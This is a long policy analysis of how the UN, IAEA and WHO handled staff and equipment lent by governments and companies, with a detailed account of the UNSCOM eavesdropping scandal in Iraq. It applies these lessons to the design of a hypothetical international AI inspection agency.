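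Cuba's delegate accused some states of wanting to infiltrate the Secretariat, influence its decisions and obtain sensitive information. As proof, she said these governments preferred lending people to proposing them for established posts. This is weak evidence, because lending may simply be quicker. Several delegates also objected to borrowed staff in the office of internal oversight, which investigates the UN itself. The office had only one borrowed staff member in March 1997, a German, but even one could be a risk because the office has access to other departments' files.

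The United States and the European Union defended the practice. The US delegate warned that paying for all these posts from the regular budget would break its spending ceiling, but he agreed that staff rules should bind gratis personnel. The EU opposed a proposal to cap the share of gratis personnel in any one unit, because UNSCOM, among others, depended almost entirely on them or on other people paid from outside the regular budget. Singapore took a middle position. It accepted gratis personnel even in senior posts, provided that they were accountable to the UN and that every member state had a chance to nominate them.

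### The limits of resolution 51/243

On 15 September 1997, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 51/243, *Gratis personnel provided by Governments and other entities* (1997), without a vote. The resolution allowed the Secretary-General to accept type II personnel only to provide very specialised expertise that the UN lacked, after the Assembly had approved a budget, or to give urgent, temporary help with a new or expanded mandate.

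The Assembly also ruled out borrowing staff to save money. Gratis personnel had to take on the same obligations as staff, including the ban on outside instructions, and the UN had to tell all member states when it needed them. The Secretary-General had to report every quarter on whom he had accepted and phase out everyone who did not fit the new rules.

The UN's *Phasing out the use of gratis personnel in the Secretariat* (1997) gives a total of 204 gratis personnel on 1 November 1997, down from 334 in March. About half of this fall was in humanitarian affairs, where the count dropped from 71 to three. But the Secretary-General expected that office to go on relying on many gratis personnel and planned to class them as type I, which the new limits did not cover. Some of the apparent reduction was therefore probably reclassification.

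Elsewhere the UN was slower. The Secretary-General wanted until the end of 1999 to phase out the peacekeeping officers, because withdrawing them suddenly would have seriously weakened the department. In October 1998, members complained in the UN General Assembly's *Gratis personnel provided by Governments and other entities* (1998) that he had not shown all these officers had rare expertise. They also noted that the two tribunals had broken the rules by using free staff to make up for the Secretariat's slow recruitment. The Secretary-General promised to finish recruiting replacements by 28 February 1999.

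An AI agency could easily fit most of the people it wanted to borrow into the two exceptions in UN General Assembly resolution 51/243, because it could call nearly every frontier engineer a very specialised expert and its whole mandate would be new. A rule modelled on the resolution would need an end date for the "new mandate" exception. It would probably also need a limit on the share of borrowed staff in each unit, a measure the EU opposed. If no more than a tenth of an inspection team could be on loan, a lender could not stop the team's work by withdrawing its people.

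The UN tightened other rules as well. Under its guidance in *Restrictions on use*, gratis personnel may not normally supervise staff. They must also wait six months after their service ends before applying for a Secretariat post. This waiting period makes it harder for a government to turn a loan into a permanent appointment.

Borrowing has nevertheless grown again. The UN used 6,166 gratis personnel in 2022 and 2023, according to the UN's *Composition of the Secretariat* (2025). More than 80% were interns, but the number of type II personnel nearly tripled from the previous two years. The UN said this was mainly because it needed skills it did not have, such as training people to use heavy equipment and deal with improvised bombs. Fifty-seven countries and other entities supplied type II personnel or technical cooperation experts, up from 19.

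Government money also helps people into permanent jobs. Associate experts are junior staff whose governments pay for them. Of the 2,612 who worked in the Secretariat over ten years, 966 moved into staff posts at some point, and nearly 88% of those who moved came from developed countries. The practice is not improper, and the UN regards it as a useful source of young recruits, but a state could use it to get more of its nationals into an AI agency by paying for their first two years.

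### Cost-free experts at the IAEA

The IAEA still relies on its members for experts. *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2024), a report by the US Congress's audit office (GAO), found that the United States, 22 other countries and the European Commission ran programmes to support the agency's nuclear inspections. In 2022 the US programme gave $31 million in cash and in-kind support in response to more than 100 requests, some of them for technical experts. This voluntary contribution was equal to nearly a fifth of the IAEA's own budget for this work, which was about $161 million.

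The IAEA publishes less about cost-free experts than about its regular staff. Its 2025 staffing report covers people in regular-budget posts and consultants, and its 2025 figures on women in the Secretariat exclude cost-free experts. Member states can find general information about these experts on an internal portal. The staffing report does cover junior professional officers, another group that states fund. Sixteen countries, including the United States, China and Russia, have agreements to supply these officers, and members funded 57 of them between June 2023 and June 2025.

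The work borrowed experts do matters more than their number. An earlier GAO report noted that the US State Department planned to support a senior cost-free expert who would help the IAEA plan and prioritise its work on nuclear security. The auditors saw this as progress, because the programme lacked clear priorities. The arrangement also meant that a member state would pay someone who helped decide what the agency did first. At an AI agency, a person in that position might help choose which data centres to inspect this year, and nobody could easily tell whether a site had been left until next year as a favour.

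### Why WHO refuses staff on loan from companies

WHO accepts staff on loan from some outside bodies but not from companies. In May 2016 its member states adopted the *Framework of Engagement with Non-State Actors*, which has separate policies for companies, charities and other nongovernmental organisations, philanthropic foundations and universities. The full clause on company staff reads, "WHO does not accept secondments from private sector entities". Gopakumar (2016), in *WHO*, reports that members agreed on this ban in April, on the first of three days of negotiations.

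WHO's members questioned whether non-state actors should second people at all while they were drafting the framework, according to a WHO paper on the talks. They also feared that companies would use their links with WHO for promotion, pay for its information gathering, and pass money to it through other organisations. A company that lent WHO an employee could gain in similar ways, by advertising the connection and having someone see WHO's work from inside.

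Members had not agreed on how to treat staff lent by universities, foundations and nongovernmental organisations, and the ban left that question open. In 2017 WHO's secretariat proposed letting people from these institutions fill sensitive positions. Some countries questioned the criteria at that year's World Health Assembly, but Intellectual Property Watch (2017) reported that WHO told them it would only record their comments. The criteria for borrowing staff from nongovernmental organisations were still among the papers for the WHO Executive Board's meeting in February 2026.

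Third World Network, a campaigning organisation, argued in *WHO Secretariat bypasses FENSA restrictions on private sector secondments* (2020) that companies were getting around the ban by having employees work at WHO on "nil-remuneration" contracts, which it considered secondments under another name. WHO may have seen a real legal difference between the two. Either way, a ban that names one type of contract encourages people to use another. An AI agency would do better to refuse anyone whom a frontier lab is still paying or whose job a lab is holding open, whatever type of contract they are on.

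Such a rule would also need to cover intermediaries. A frontier lab could fund a university institute or foundation that then lends the agency an engineer who used to work at the lab and expects to return.

### The case for using industry experts anyway

A ban like WHO's would deprive an AI agency of more expertise than it does WHO. Many people who understand vaccines or tobacco work in universities, hospitals and health ministries, but few experts on frontier AI work outside the labs. Without help from people at the labs, an agency might write a standard that a lab could satisfy while ignoring its purpose, or fail to recognise a new training method. Such mistakes would benefit the labs even if no one had tried to influence the agency.

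Instead of banning experts with industry ties, an agency can let them advise if they declare those ties and someone else makes the decision. The IAEA does something like this with its consultants. Its members have asked it to ensure that consultants do not create conflicts of interest or gain a commercial advantage. In response, the agency strengthened the conflict-of-interest terms in their contracts and told hiring managers to look for conflicts when choosing consultants. It has not published evidence of how often these checks find conflicts.

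Disclosing conflicts of interest helps most when the agency can choose someone else. If a reactor specialist has worked for the company under inspection, the IAEA can look for another among many countries and firms. An AI agency would find that nearly all of the few hundred people at the centre of frontier AI work had a conflict, and it would still need some of them.

An agency could put engineers from competing labs on the same advisory panel, so that each had a reason to object to a rule that favored only a rival. They would be less likely to object to a rule that was lenient toward every lab. Such a panel could therefore be quite good at comparing technical methods but bad at deciding how strict a safety threshold should be. The agency's own staff should make that decision.

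### One engineer, two contracts

Suppose a frontier lab offers an engineer to the agency for 18 months to help check whether data centres are running the workloads they declared. She could stay on the lab's payroll, or she could take unpaid leave, sign an agency contract and swear the agency's oath while the lab keeps her job open. The two arrangements affect the four channels of influence as follows.

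| Channel | On loan, with lab pay | On unpaid leave, with an agency contract |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions | Open: the lab is still her employer | Closed in law: the loyalty clause binds her and the agency can dismiss her |
| Career prospects | Open | Open |
| Money | Open | Partly closed: the lab stops her salary, but she may still own its shares |
| Access to information | Open | Open, though she owes the agency a duty of secrecy |

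An agency contract helps most with the risk that the engineer takes orders from the lab. If she is on loan, the agency can ask her to sign a promise not to take such orders, but if she breaks it, the most the agency can easily do is send her back early to the lab that gave them. On an agency contract, she would be breaking her terms of employment, and the agency could dismiss her and put the dismissal on her record. Dismissal would still worry her less than it would worry a colleague with no job to go to.

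Neither contract does much to reduce the lab's influence over her career. In 18 months her managers at the lab will decide on her pay, her projects and perhaps her promotion, and she knows who they are. Only resigning from the lab would break that link, and even then she might hope to be rehired. Share ownership needs a separate rule, because she can hold shares under either contract.

A staff member on loan from an AI company will take home what she has learned about rival labs, and the agency can reduce this risk only by controlling what she sees. It could have her train inspectors, or build and test measurement tools on the agency's own computers, and keep her away from rivals' sites and files. Permanent staff would also need to test her tools, since she might know which kinds of workload the tools miss.

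If the lab pays her $600,000 a year and the agency pays $200,000, the safer contract, with unpaid leave from the lab, costs her $600,000 over the 18 months. Few people would accept that, and the lab would be tempted to make up the difference, which would restore the financial tie that the agency contract was supposed to remove.

A pooled fund could pay the difference instead. In 1997 Pakistan proposed similar trust funds, from which the Secretary-General could hire regular UN staff, and WHO's members also preferred to pool money from companies. Governments could require every frontier lab to contribute to the AI agency's fund, and the agency would decide whom to hire and what to pay them. No lab could then reward or punish a particular engineer through her salary. Paying 50 engineers an extra $400,000 each would cost $20 million a year, less than the United States voluntarily gave the IAEA's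 inspection programme in 2022.

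## What happened when UN inspectors in Iraq worked with intelligence services?

The UN Special Commission on Iraq (UNSCOM) got into more trouble than any other UN body that relied on borrowed staff in the 1990s. American intelligence agencies used its weapons inspections to eavesdrop on Iraq's security forces. US officials have admitted part of this, and the rest comes from unnamed sources or from a former inspector who had fallen out with his own government.

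The Security Council created UNSCOM in April 1991, after a US-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait. Resolution 687 required Iraq to give up its weapons of mass destruction and kept economic sanctions on the country until it did. No international arms agency had ever tried to disarm a country against its will, according to the American television documentary *Spying on Saddam* (Frontline, 1999). UNSCOM dealt with missiles and with chemical and biological weapons, while the IAEA handled Iraq's nuclear programme with UNSCOM's support.

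UNSCOM began as a panel of 21 experts with no permanent staff and no UN budget. Crossette (1999), in *Reports of U.S. Spying Dim Outlook for Iraq Inspections*, writes that it relied on donations, mostly American, until Iraqi oil sales began to pay for it about two years before it collapsed. More than 40 countries lent it inspectors, aircraft and surveillance equipment. UNSCOM expected some of the people it borrowed to come from intelligence work. Charles Duelfer, its American deputy chairman, asked where else it could have found them, since "the Red Cross doesn't have chemical weapons experts." UNSCOM had no means of checking the people it was lent.

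### Why UNSCOM turned to intelligence

The Council's plan assumed that Iraq would declare its weapons and that inspectors would check the declaration. Iraq hid the weapons instead. In 1991 guards at a military base refused to admit a team led by David Kay, an American, but let some of its members climb a water tower inside the gate. From there they saw trucks leaving by the back. The inspectors chased the trucks and, though the Iraqis fired over their heads, came away with photographs of calutrons, giant magnets for enriching uranium.

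That kind of luck did not last. The Washington Post's *Nuclear Needles in an Iraqi Haystack* reported in June 1992 that the inspectors were running out of leads, and that their success had always depended on defectors' tips and satellite photographs. In July inspectors surrounded the agriculture ministry in Baghdad, where they believed Iraq kept an archive on its weapons programmes. Iraq refused them entry, crowds pelted their cars, and the Security Council did nothing. The team withdrew after someone tried to stab an inspector. When inspectors got in weeks later, they found no documents.

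UNSCOM couldn't collect most of this information itself. According to the Washington Institute's *Uncovering Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction*, the commission relied on intelligence from governments, which its own experts then assessed. Its most useful source was the U-2, an American spy plane that began flying for UNSCOM in August 1991. UNSCOM chose the targets, the US Air Force flew the missions, and the United States paid for them.

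To interpret the photographs, UNSCOM set up an Information Assessment Unit in New York in September 1991. One of its first members was Scott Ritter, an intelligence officer who had just left the US Marines. He described the early years in *Scott Ritter* (Sutterlin, 1998), an oral history interview for Yale University. The United States, Britain, Canada and Australia ran an office in Bahrain called Gateway, where they briefed inspection teams before they entered Iraq and debriefed them afterwards. UNSCOM could sometimes win disputes with the United States, its main supplier of intelligence. At first the Americans showed satellite pictures at Gateway only to other Americans. Ritter said that after UNSCOM's staff threatened to stop using the office, the Americans let UNSCOM decide who needed to see the pictures, and this often included Russians and French.

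In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, a son-in-law of the Iraqi president, Saddam Hussein, defected to Jordan and revealed how much Iraq was still hiding. The special security units that guarded Saddam also moved weapons parts and documents around the country to keep them from the inspectors. UNSCOM decided it needed to listen to the units' radios.

### Scott Ritter and the CIA

Much of what is publicly known about the CIA's early role comes from Ritter, who took part in the secret work and later became its best-known critic. He led many of the most intrusive inspections before he resigned in August 1998. By then the FBI was investigating whether he had improperly given secrets to Israel. He says he revealed details of intelligence operations only after officials leaked news of the investigation.

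Ritter's reliability is in dispute. Richard Butler, the Australian diplomat who chaired UNSCOM from 1997 to 1999, told Scoblic (1999), in *The Lessons and Legacy of UNSCOM*, that Ritter claimed to have been at conversations he had missed and described a meeting that never took place. In October 1998, Ritter told Sutterlin that Iraq still held a large portion of what it wanted to keep. Yet when he published a book in 2005 accusing the CIA of sabotaging UNSCOM, Democracy Now!'s *Scott Ritter on the Untold Story* (2005) introduced him as someone who had not been wrong about Iraq's weapons.

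In an interview published with Frontline's *Spying on Saddam*, Ritter says the CIA's help began with a hunt for Scud missiles in December 1991. US intelligence set up a cell at the CIA to plan inspections, and the cell drew on the agency's covert action branch. Its staff included a paramilitary specialist whom Ritter calls "Moe Dobbs". Dobbs and his team helped plan inspections and pass on intelligence. Ritter says that Rolf Ekéus, the Swedish diplomat who chaired UNSCOM until 1997, knew whom they worked for, but that nobody talked about it.

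Ritter's most serious suggestion is that the CIA may have used an inspection in June 1996 to support a coup against Saddam. Nine of the CIA's covert operatives were on the inspection team, which visited sites of the Special Republican Guard, one of the units protecting Saddam. The United States was backing the coup, and the plotters were counting on parts of the same force. An Iraqi told Ritter that someone was using the inspectors to help the plotters. Ritter angrily rejected this but later came to think the Iraqis had reason to worry. He concedes that he has no direct evidence that the operatives did anything except UNSCOM's work.

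The timing proves little, because UNSCOM had its own reasons to inspect a unit that hid weapons. But with nine covert operatives on its team, UNSCOM had no good way to show the Iraqis that they were wrong.

### Scanners in backpacks

The eavesdropping started with commercial scanners and recorders that inspectors could carry. A Washington Post article of 8 January 1999, which Klevnas reproduced in *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying?*, traces the idea to a trip Ritter made to Israel in 1995, when he asked Israeli intelligence for the equipment. Ekéus approved its use in "special collection missions" in 1996.

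Inspectors worked out which frequencies the Iraqi security units used and recorded their traffic. They couldn't decode the messages, so couriers took the recordings to Britain, Israel and the United States. Some of the messages were warnings that inspectors were coming, or orders to hide things, but by the time anyone had decoded them, the inspection was over. The recordings still helped UNSCOM learn how Iraq's concealment worked, especially when it combined them with other sources. In a campaign called "Shake the Tree", Ritter's team arrived at sites without warning to provoke a reaction, while a U-2 plane photographed any movement and other inspectors recorded the radio traffic.

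In *US Used UN to Spy on Iraq, Aides Say* (Lynch, 1999), Ekéus said that UNSCOM's inspectors had run and controlled the programme. Ritter agreed, and said his team would "dump" anything it learned about Saddam's personal safety. But UNSCOM had already lost control of some of the results. Gellman's *UNSCOM colluded with US* quotes a memo that Ekéus gave the CIA's director, John Deutch, in September 1996. Ekéus wrote that UNSCOM had carried out three special collection missions since January but was still "denied access to the data". The memo doesn't fit very well with Ritter's account, in which a strong chairman restrained the Americans until a weak one took over.

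Ekéus also saw the political danger. He says he warned Security Council members early in 1997 that tracking weapons could produce information useful for tracking Saddam.

### The American takeover in 1998

By the end of 1997, Butler and his colleagues worried about what would happen if Iraqi guards searched an inspector and found a scanner. In March 1998 the United States replaced the portable equipment with automatic monitors hidden in ordinary-looking objects. Time magazine reported that US military intelligence sent specialists into Baghdad as part of an UNSCOM team to install them. The monitors followed only the frequencies that interested the National Security Agency (NSA), the main US eavesdropping service, and sent the signals by satellite to NSA headquarters in Maryland, where analysts decoded and translated them.

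American officials said the change was meant to protect inspectors. Ritter said Washington pressed Britain and Israel to leave so that it would have the intelligence to itself. According to Time, the British were tired of listening to thousands of hours of Arabic conversation, 99% of it useless. Ritter also said, in *A Most Unusual Collection Agency* (Vest and Madsen, 1999), that the British pulled out because the Americans would not explain how they planned to use the data. These accounts could all be partly true, and in each of them a system that had involved analysts from three countries ended up with analysts from only one.

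Ritter also said that Washington required the equipment's operator to be a foreigner with a US security clearance. Few people qualified, but the eavesdropping agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand share clearances under an old intelligence agreement. After the British left, Ritter asked Australia for a specialist, who reached Baghdad in July 1998.

Early in August the Australian told Ritter privately that he was handling a very large volume of data and that nobody told him whether any of it was useful. He said that, in his experience, this was a massive intelligence operation that went beyond what UNSCOM was supposed to do. Ritter is the only source for these doubts, and by then he had his own quarrel with the Americans. But the complaint about feedback is plausible, because an operator whose equipment sent everything to Maryland would have had little way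 of knowing what happened to it.

Ritter resigned later that month. He complained that UNSCOM had received no briefings based on the new system. US officials replied that they had cut off only Ritter, partly because he had married a Russian and partly because of the FBI investigation. They also said that UNSCOM's leaders received everything relevant to their work. The Irish Times' *UN must 'act firmly' on US spy charges* cites two sources who told The Wall Street Journal that the NSA sent some of the data back.

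### What came out in January 1999

The story broke on 6 January 1999, less than three weeks after the United States and Britain bombed Iraq. Advisers to Kofi Annan, the UN Secretary-General, told Gellman that Annan had convincing evidence that UNSCOM had helped Washington gather intelligence to undermine the Iraqi government. The advisers were hardly neutral, since some acknowledged that Annan was trying to pressure Butler to resign.

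Annan's spokesman responded to the allegations the same day. According to the United Nations' *Secretary-General Replies to 'Washington Post' Story on UNSCOM Assisting United States Intelligence* (1999), he said that Annan had no evidence of any kind, "only rumours", and that overseeing UNSCOM was the Security Council's job. The statement denied knowledge of spying but didn't say whether it had happened. William Arkin, an American military analyst quoted by the blog emptywheel, later wrote that Annan's office had hired him in 1998 to look into the allegations, and that UNSCOM was indeed being used. If he is right, the office was taking the rumours more seriously than its statement suggested.

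Butler went further than Annan and denied that UNSCOM had spied or helped anyone else to spy. The US State Department was more careful. According to *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999), the department's spokesman said that, as he understood it, the United States had never worked with UNSCOM to collect information "for the purpose of undermining the Iraqi regime". Lippman and Goshko noted that this did not rule out collecting information to find weapons and then using it for something else.

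Two days after the first stories, anonymous US officials confirmed most of the radio operation to The Washington Post. Until then, US officials had denied using intelligence connected with UNSCOM for American purposes. They now said Washington had kept any intelligence unrelated to weapons, including material that might help it destabilise Saddam's government. They called this material a bonus that had proved of little value.

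Ritter believes American planners used his team's findings to choose targets for the December bombing, because the bombs hit the sleeping quarters at a barracks in Tikrit that nobody outside Iraq had known about before his inspection. Butler doubted that the Pentagon would rely on any one source for such a decision. US officials conceded to Time that the intercepts could have given details of possible bombing targets, but said they added little to what the United States already had.

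### The antennas in the camera relays

On 2 March 1999 The Washington Post reported a separate operation. UNSCOM had put video cameras in Iraqi factories and other sites, and its staff had to drive to each site to change the tapes and batteries. The United States offered to build radio relays that would send the pictures straight to UNSCOM's office in Baghdad. According to the Post, the technicians who installed the relays in 1996 were intelligence operatives, and they hid antennas in them that could pick up microwave signals between Iraqi commanders and their units.

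Springer, in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, points out that, unlike the radio scanning, this was done without UNSCOM's knowledge and was meant to gather military information unrelated to banned weapons. CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* adds, citing the Post, that at least two other technicians the US government lent to run the cameras worked for the CIA.

The Post relied on unnamed government employees and documents, and the US government declined to comment directly. A White House spokesman said only that everything the United States did was meant to support UNSCOM, and he would not discuss whether UNSCOM had known. Ekéus told Frontline that the operation was wrong and showed "a fatal lack of judgment". Butler told Scoblic that he knew what he had approved, but "I cannot know what I didn't know".

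The public positions of those involved were as follows.

| Question | US officials | Ritter | UN officials |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Did inspectors record Iraqi security radio in 1996 and 1997? | Yes | Yes, and it was his idea | Ekéus: yes, under UNSCOM's control |
| Did the United States take over in 1998? | Yes, to protect inspectors | Yes, by bullying its way in | Butler: denied handing over control |
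| Did it keep information for its own use? | Yes, as a by-product | Yes, including for bombing | Annan: had no evidence |
| Did it hide antennas in the camera relays? | Would not comment directly | Would neither confirm nor deny | Annan, Butler and Ekéus: knew of no such operation |

The American officials' account of the 1998 takeover contradicts Butler's more than Ritter's. The officials had little reason to invent an admission that embarrassed their own government, so Ritter is probably right that UNSCOM lost control, whatever the motive.

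### The case for using intelligence

UNSCOM needed secret information to do its job. Kay, who had no sympathy with Ritter's later accusations, told Frontline that he would probably never have found anything without satellite photographs and other intelligence. In late 1995 an Israeli tip led divers to dozens of missile gyroscopes that Iraq had dumped in the Tigris. The Security Council had told all states to help UNSCOM, including by giving it information.

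American officials argued that Iraq was to blame for the eavesdropping because it had put the units that protected Saddam in charge of hiding the weapons. Those units used the same coded frequencies for both jobs, so nobody could listen for talk about the weapons without also hearing about Saddam's security. This is a good defence of the radio scanning, but it doesn't justify keeping UNSCOM from seeing its own recordings. It also doesn't apply to the antennas, which were aimed at ordinary military communications.

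The benefits of eavesdropping are also less clear than those of photographs and tips. Ritter was proud of the concealment inspections, but when Sutterlin pressed him on their results, he said, "Did we find a weapon, no. We proved they were lying." He blamed Iraqi guards, who often stopped his teams at gunpoint or delayed them for hours.

The United States was not the only member that used its inspectors to gather information. UNSCOM officials told Crossette that early warnings of inspections had reached Iraq, apparently through Russians. Ritter said that Russian diplomats visited Russian inspectors in Baghdad, questioned them and then briefed the Iraqi government. Butler knew that members of his staff were leaking reports to their home governments, and he stressed that he did not mean Americans. He thought Russia's complaints about American spying were "crocodile tears". But UNSCOM depended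 more on the United States than on other members. Any inspector can leak a plan or a document, but only a country that supplies the equipment can use the agency's own network to eavesdrop.

### What ended the inspections

The inspections had stopped before the public learned of the spying. Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* records that Iraq banned inspections on 5 August 1998 and monitoring on 31 October. Inspectors returned briefly in November, but Iraq obstructed them, and Butler reported this to the Council. UNSCOM pulled its staff out just before the American and British air strikes of 16 to 19 December, and the staff never went back. Iraq said it would discuss new monitors only after sanctions ended.

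UNSCOM was also losing the support of the Council. Russia, France and China wanted to lift the sanctions and move to long-term monitoring, and all three had commercial reasons to do so. The United States had also weakened Iraq's incentive to cooperate. Secretary of State Madeleine Albright indicated in a 1997 speech that sanctions would stay even if Iraq disarmed, as long as Saddam remained in power.

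The spying reports made it much harder to restart inspections. Russia's UN ambassador said Butler could not be trusted and must go, while France wanted inspections that did not rely on officials lent by governments, according to RFE/RL, a US-funded broadcaster. Russia had long wanted Butler out, but it could now cite the American press for support, as the Jamestown Foundation's *Moscow Slams UNSCOM Chief* noted. On 4 February 1999 Butler announced he would not seek another term, and he left on 30 June.

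People who had worked with UNSCOM disagreed about who had destroyed it. Ritter mostly blamed American policy, and Butler for following it. Kay thought Iraq had undermined the commission and Ritter had then destroyed it by talking. The order of events suggests that Iraq's bans and the December strikes did the most damage, because they had already removed the inspectors. But UNSCOM had survived seven years of Iraqi obstruction and several earlier withdrawals. This time it needed the Council to insist on its return, and the spying reports gave members who were tired of the commission a respectable reason not to insist.

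In March, a UN panel still found that Iraq needed inspections and that they should, if anything, be more intrusive. This was unsurprising, since 14 of the panel's 20 members came from UNSCOM or the IAEA. The panel also advised UNSCOM to use UN employees instead of experts on loan wherever possible, which influenced the rules for UNSCOM's successor.

### Where staffing and control failed

One failure was that inspectors on loan from governments had divided loyalties. They signed an agreement not to report to their governments without the chairman's permission. Ekéus knew that a missile expert on loan from Washington would have to tell his employer something, so he allowed reporting to governments that were open with him. Ritter says requiring permission made little difference, because all the inspectors supplied by governments privately briefed their governments, as did many of the academics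 and people from industry.

Ritter's own case was no better. The UN paid him from September 1991 until February 1994. When he returned for good in July 1995, the US Department of Defense paid him, on a contract he had to get renewed every six months, because new staffing rules prevented the UN from hiring him. At some point he began to suspect that the United States was collecting intelligence in Iraq under UNSCOM's cover and without Ekéus's knowledge. He took his suspicion to Duelfer, who was also American. Ritter says Duelfer advised him to stop digging or risk trouble with the FBI. Ritter wrote Duelfer a memo of a page and a half and took the matter no further. He never told Ekéus, and later explained, "I'm American, above all else." An AI agency would need a way for staff to report such suspicions without going through a colleague from the country or company under suspicion.

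UNSCOM also used equipment that it could not audit. It accepted the relays because they solved a real problem, but the people who knew what was inside them worked for the state that had supplied them. Butler admitted that someone might have added an extra circuit to listen to other traffic. An AI agency could easily repeat this mistake with a device that reads a data centre's network traffic to check what a lab is training, since the device might also be able to copy part of the model. If one member state built the device and the agency's own engineers could not take it apart, the agency would have no basis for promising that the lab's secrets were safe.

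After March 1998, the United States alone processed the raw data. Israel had given UNSCOM complete transcripts, but the NSA returned only partial ones. Some UNSCOM officials believed the agency was also delaying the work to hide how good its system was. They became so suspicious that US officials arranged for them to visit the NSA and look at the raw material. This supervised visit was a poor substitute for having a copy. Without one, UNSCOM couldn't tell whether the Americans had left something out because it was irrelevant or because they wanted to keep it to themselves.

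Finally, too few people knew what UNSCOM was doing. The Americans allowed only Butler and Duelfer to see the intercepts from the 1998 system, but UNSCOM had been secretive long before that. Ritter gave his inspection reports only to the chairman and refused to file them, because he expected French colleagues to pass them to Paris. His caution was reasonable given the leaks to Iraq. But the secrecy meant that when Iraqi guards stopped an inspection, UNSCOM could not tell the Security Council what it had hoped to find, and Iraq could call the visit a provocation.

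Because only two people knew, it mattered a great deal who they were. One was a citizen of the country that had collected the intercepts. The other was Butler, who, according to Ritter, believed that he would lose his job without American support. Butler called the idea that Washington had co-opted him a joke.

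## How can inspectors use national intelligence without serving it?

After the scandal over UNSCOM, the Security Council needed a way for inspectors in Iraq to use governments' intelligence without working for those governments. On 30 January 1999, the Council set up a panel under Brazilian ambassador Celso Amorim to work out how inspections could resume.

The panel recommended a "one-way only" relationship with intelligence providers, in which governments would give inspectors intelligence but receive none in return (Amorim, 1999, *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels*). Inspectors might still have to talk to providers to clarify a tip. They were to judge information only by its credibility and relevance to their mandate.

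The panel still wanted plenty of intelligence. It reasoned that governments would share more with an organisation they trusted to keep secrets, so it called for clear rules on who could receive, store and open sensitive files. It also wanted the UN to interpret aerial photographs itself and to buy monitoring equipment independently, which would have made it harder to hide antennas in it.

On 17 December 1999 the Council adopted resolution 1284, which replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). The vote was 11 to none, with four abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Establishes New Monitoring Commission for Iraq Adopting Resolution 1284 (1999)* (1999). Rolf Ekéus, UNSCOM's first chairman, complains in *UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000*, part of the British Iraq Inquiry's report, that the Council dissolved arguably the most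 successful inspection regime in the history of disarmament. The Washington Institute objected that the resolution limited the inspectors' independence by giving the Council a much larger role in managing them.

### What UNMOVIC changed

Hans Blix, who had run the IAEA until 1997, took charge of UNMOVIC in March 2000. Under his plan for the new body (United Nations, 2000), most staff were UN employees, bound by the Charter's ban on outside instructions. Specialists could join inspections for short periods, but only after UNMOVIC had trained them and given them UN contracts. Experts paid by governments, known as cost-free experts, needed Blix's express approval and a special reason. UNSCOM staff on government contracts had to apply for the new jobs like anyone else. About two thirds of UNSCOM's professionals had already left.

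Under Blix, UNMOVIC trained inspectors in Iraqi culture as well as weapons because he thought UNSCOM's methods had been too "Rambo" and had sometimes humiliated the Iraqis, as he told the Iraq Inquiry (2010). UNMOVIC's teams also travelled through Cyprus and stopped using Gateway, the briefing office in Bahrain.

The plan created an Office for Outside Information to handle intelligence. At UNMOVIC, only Blix and the head of this office could receive intelligence from governments. The head assessed each item and showed it only to Blix and people Blix named. The office could ask governments to explain their tips and tell them what kind of information UNMOVIC wanted, but it could not give them findings in exchange for tips.

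In practice, the one-way rule was looser. Blix, the official best known for it, told the inquiry that UNMOVIC "probably" did tell the governments that supplied tips whether it had found anything. Each government apparently learned only about its own tips. Blix said a rigid chairman would have made them wait for his report to the Security Council, but he thought some flexibility was reasonable.

Iraq had good reason to care whether inspectors shared information with governments. *Seeking the Truth* (Powell, 2004), an account of a talk Blix gave in California, describes Saddam Hussein's fear that inspectors would tell foreign intelligence agencies where Iraq kept its conventional weapons, and that those sites could then be bombed. Blix had tried to reassure the Iraqis that governments would get nothing in return for their tips.

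### What the inspections of 2002 and 2003 showed

UNMOVIC worked in Iraq from 27 November 2002 until 18 March 2003, just before the American-led invasion. It carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, 88 of which nobody had inspected before, according to the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*. Governments suggested about 100 sites, and UNMOVIC had time to visit about 30 of them. The tips led to illegally imported missile engines and a stash of nuclear documents, but not to any weapons of mass destruction.

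Blix thought this should have warned London and Washington that their sources were poor. In February 2003 he told Tony Blair, the British prime minister, that he still thought Iraq had banned items but that his faith in the intelligence had weakened. UN News' *Still no conclusions about existence of Iraq’s weapons, Blix tells Security Council* (2003) reports that he said after the invasion that UNMOVIC had found no evidence that Iraq had continued or resumed its weapons programmes. He added that items Iraq had not accounted for might still exist, but that nobody should assume they did.

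UNMOVIC also seems to have kept its plans secret better than UNSCOM. The United Nations (2003) reported to the Council that inspectors had given no notice of any of their first 550 or so visits, and had seen no convincing evidence that Iraq knew they were coming. The evening before an inspection, the chief inspector told the Iraqis when and where to send an escort, but not where the team was going.

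Staff rules only partly explain this success. Blix believed Iraq had let inspectors in mainly because of the American military build-up, and the same threat helps to explain why Iraq never refused them access to a site. The case is a better test of UNMOVIC's independence than of its ability to find hidden weapons, because Iraq had destroyed its stocks in 1991. UNMOVIC checked tips from governments that were sure Iraq had weapons, and reported that it had found no weapons while those governments were preparing for war.

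### What critics said UNMOVIC had lost

The new staff knew less about Iraq. As the first of them arrived, the Christian Science Monitor's *Inexperience marks team of inspectors* reported that three quarters of the roughly 270 inspectors had never been there. They had at least five weeks of training, but Tim McCarthy, a veteran of 15 earlier inspections, said he had needed five or six trips to grasp the scope of Iraq's programmes. Squassoni's *Iraq* (2003), a report for the US Congress, records a related worry that the best experts would not give up seniority and benefits at home for a short UN job.

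A UN contract may also do less for impartiality than its supporters hoped. Jonathan Tucker, an American who inspected Iraqi sites in 1995, told the Monitor that French and Russian inspectors tended to give Iraq the benefit of the doubt, while Americans and Britons were much more sceptical. Being paid by the UN would not necessarily change that. UNMOVIC recruited from 48 countries, yet the Arab League complained that only one, two or three of the inspectors were Arabs.

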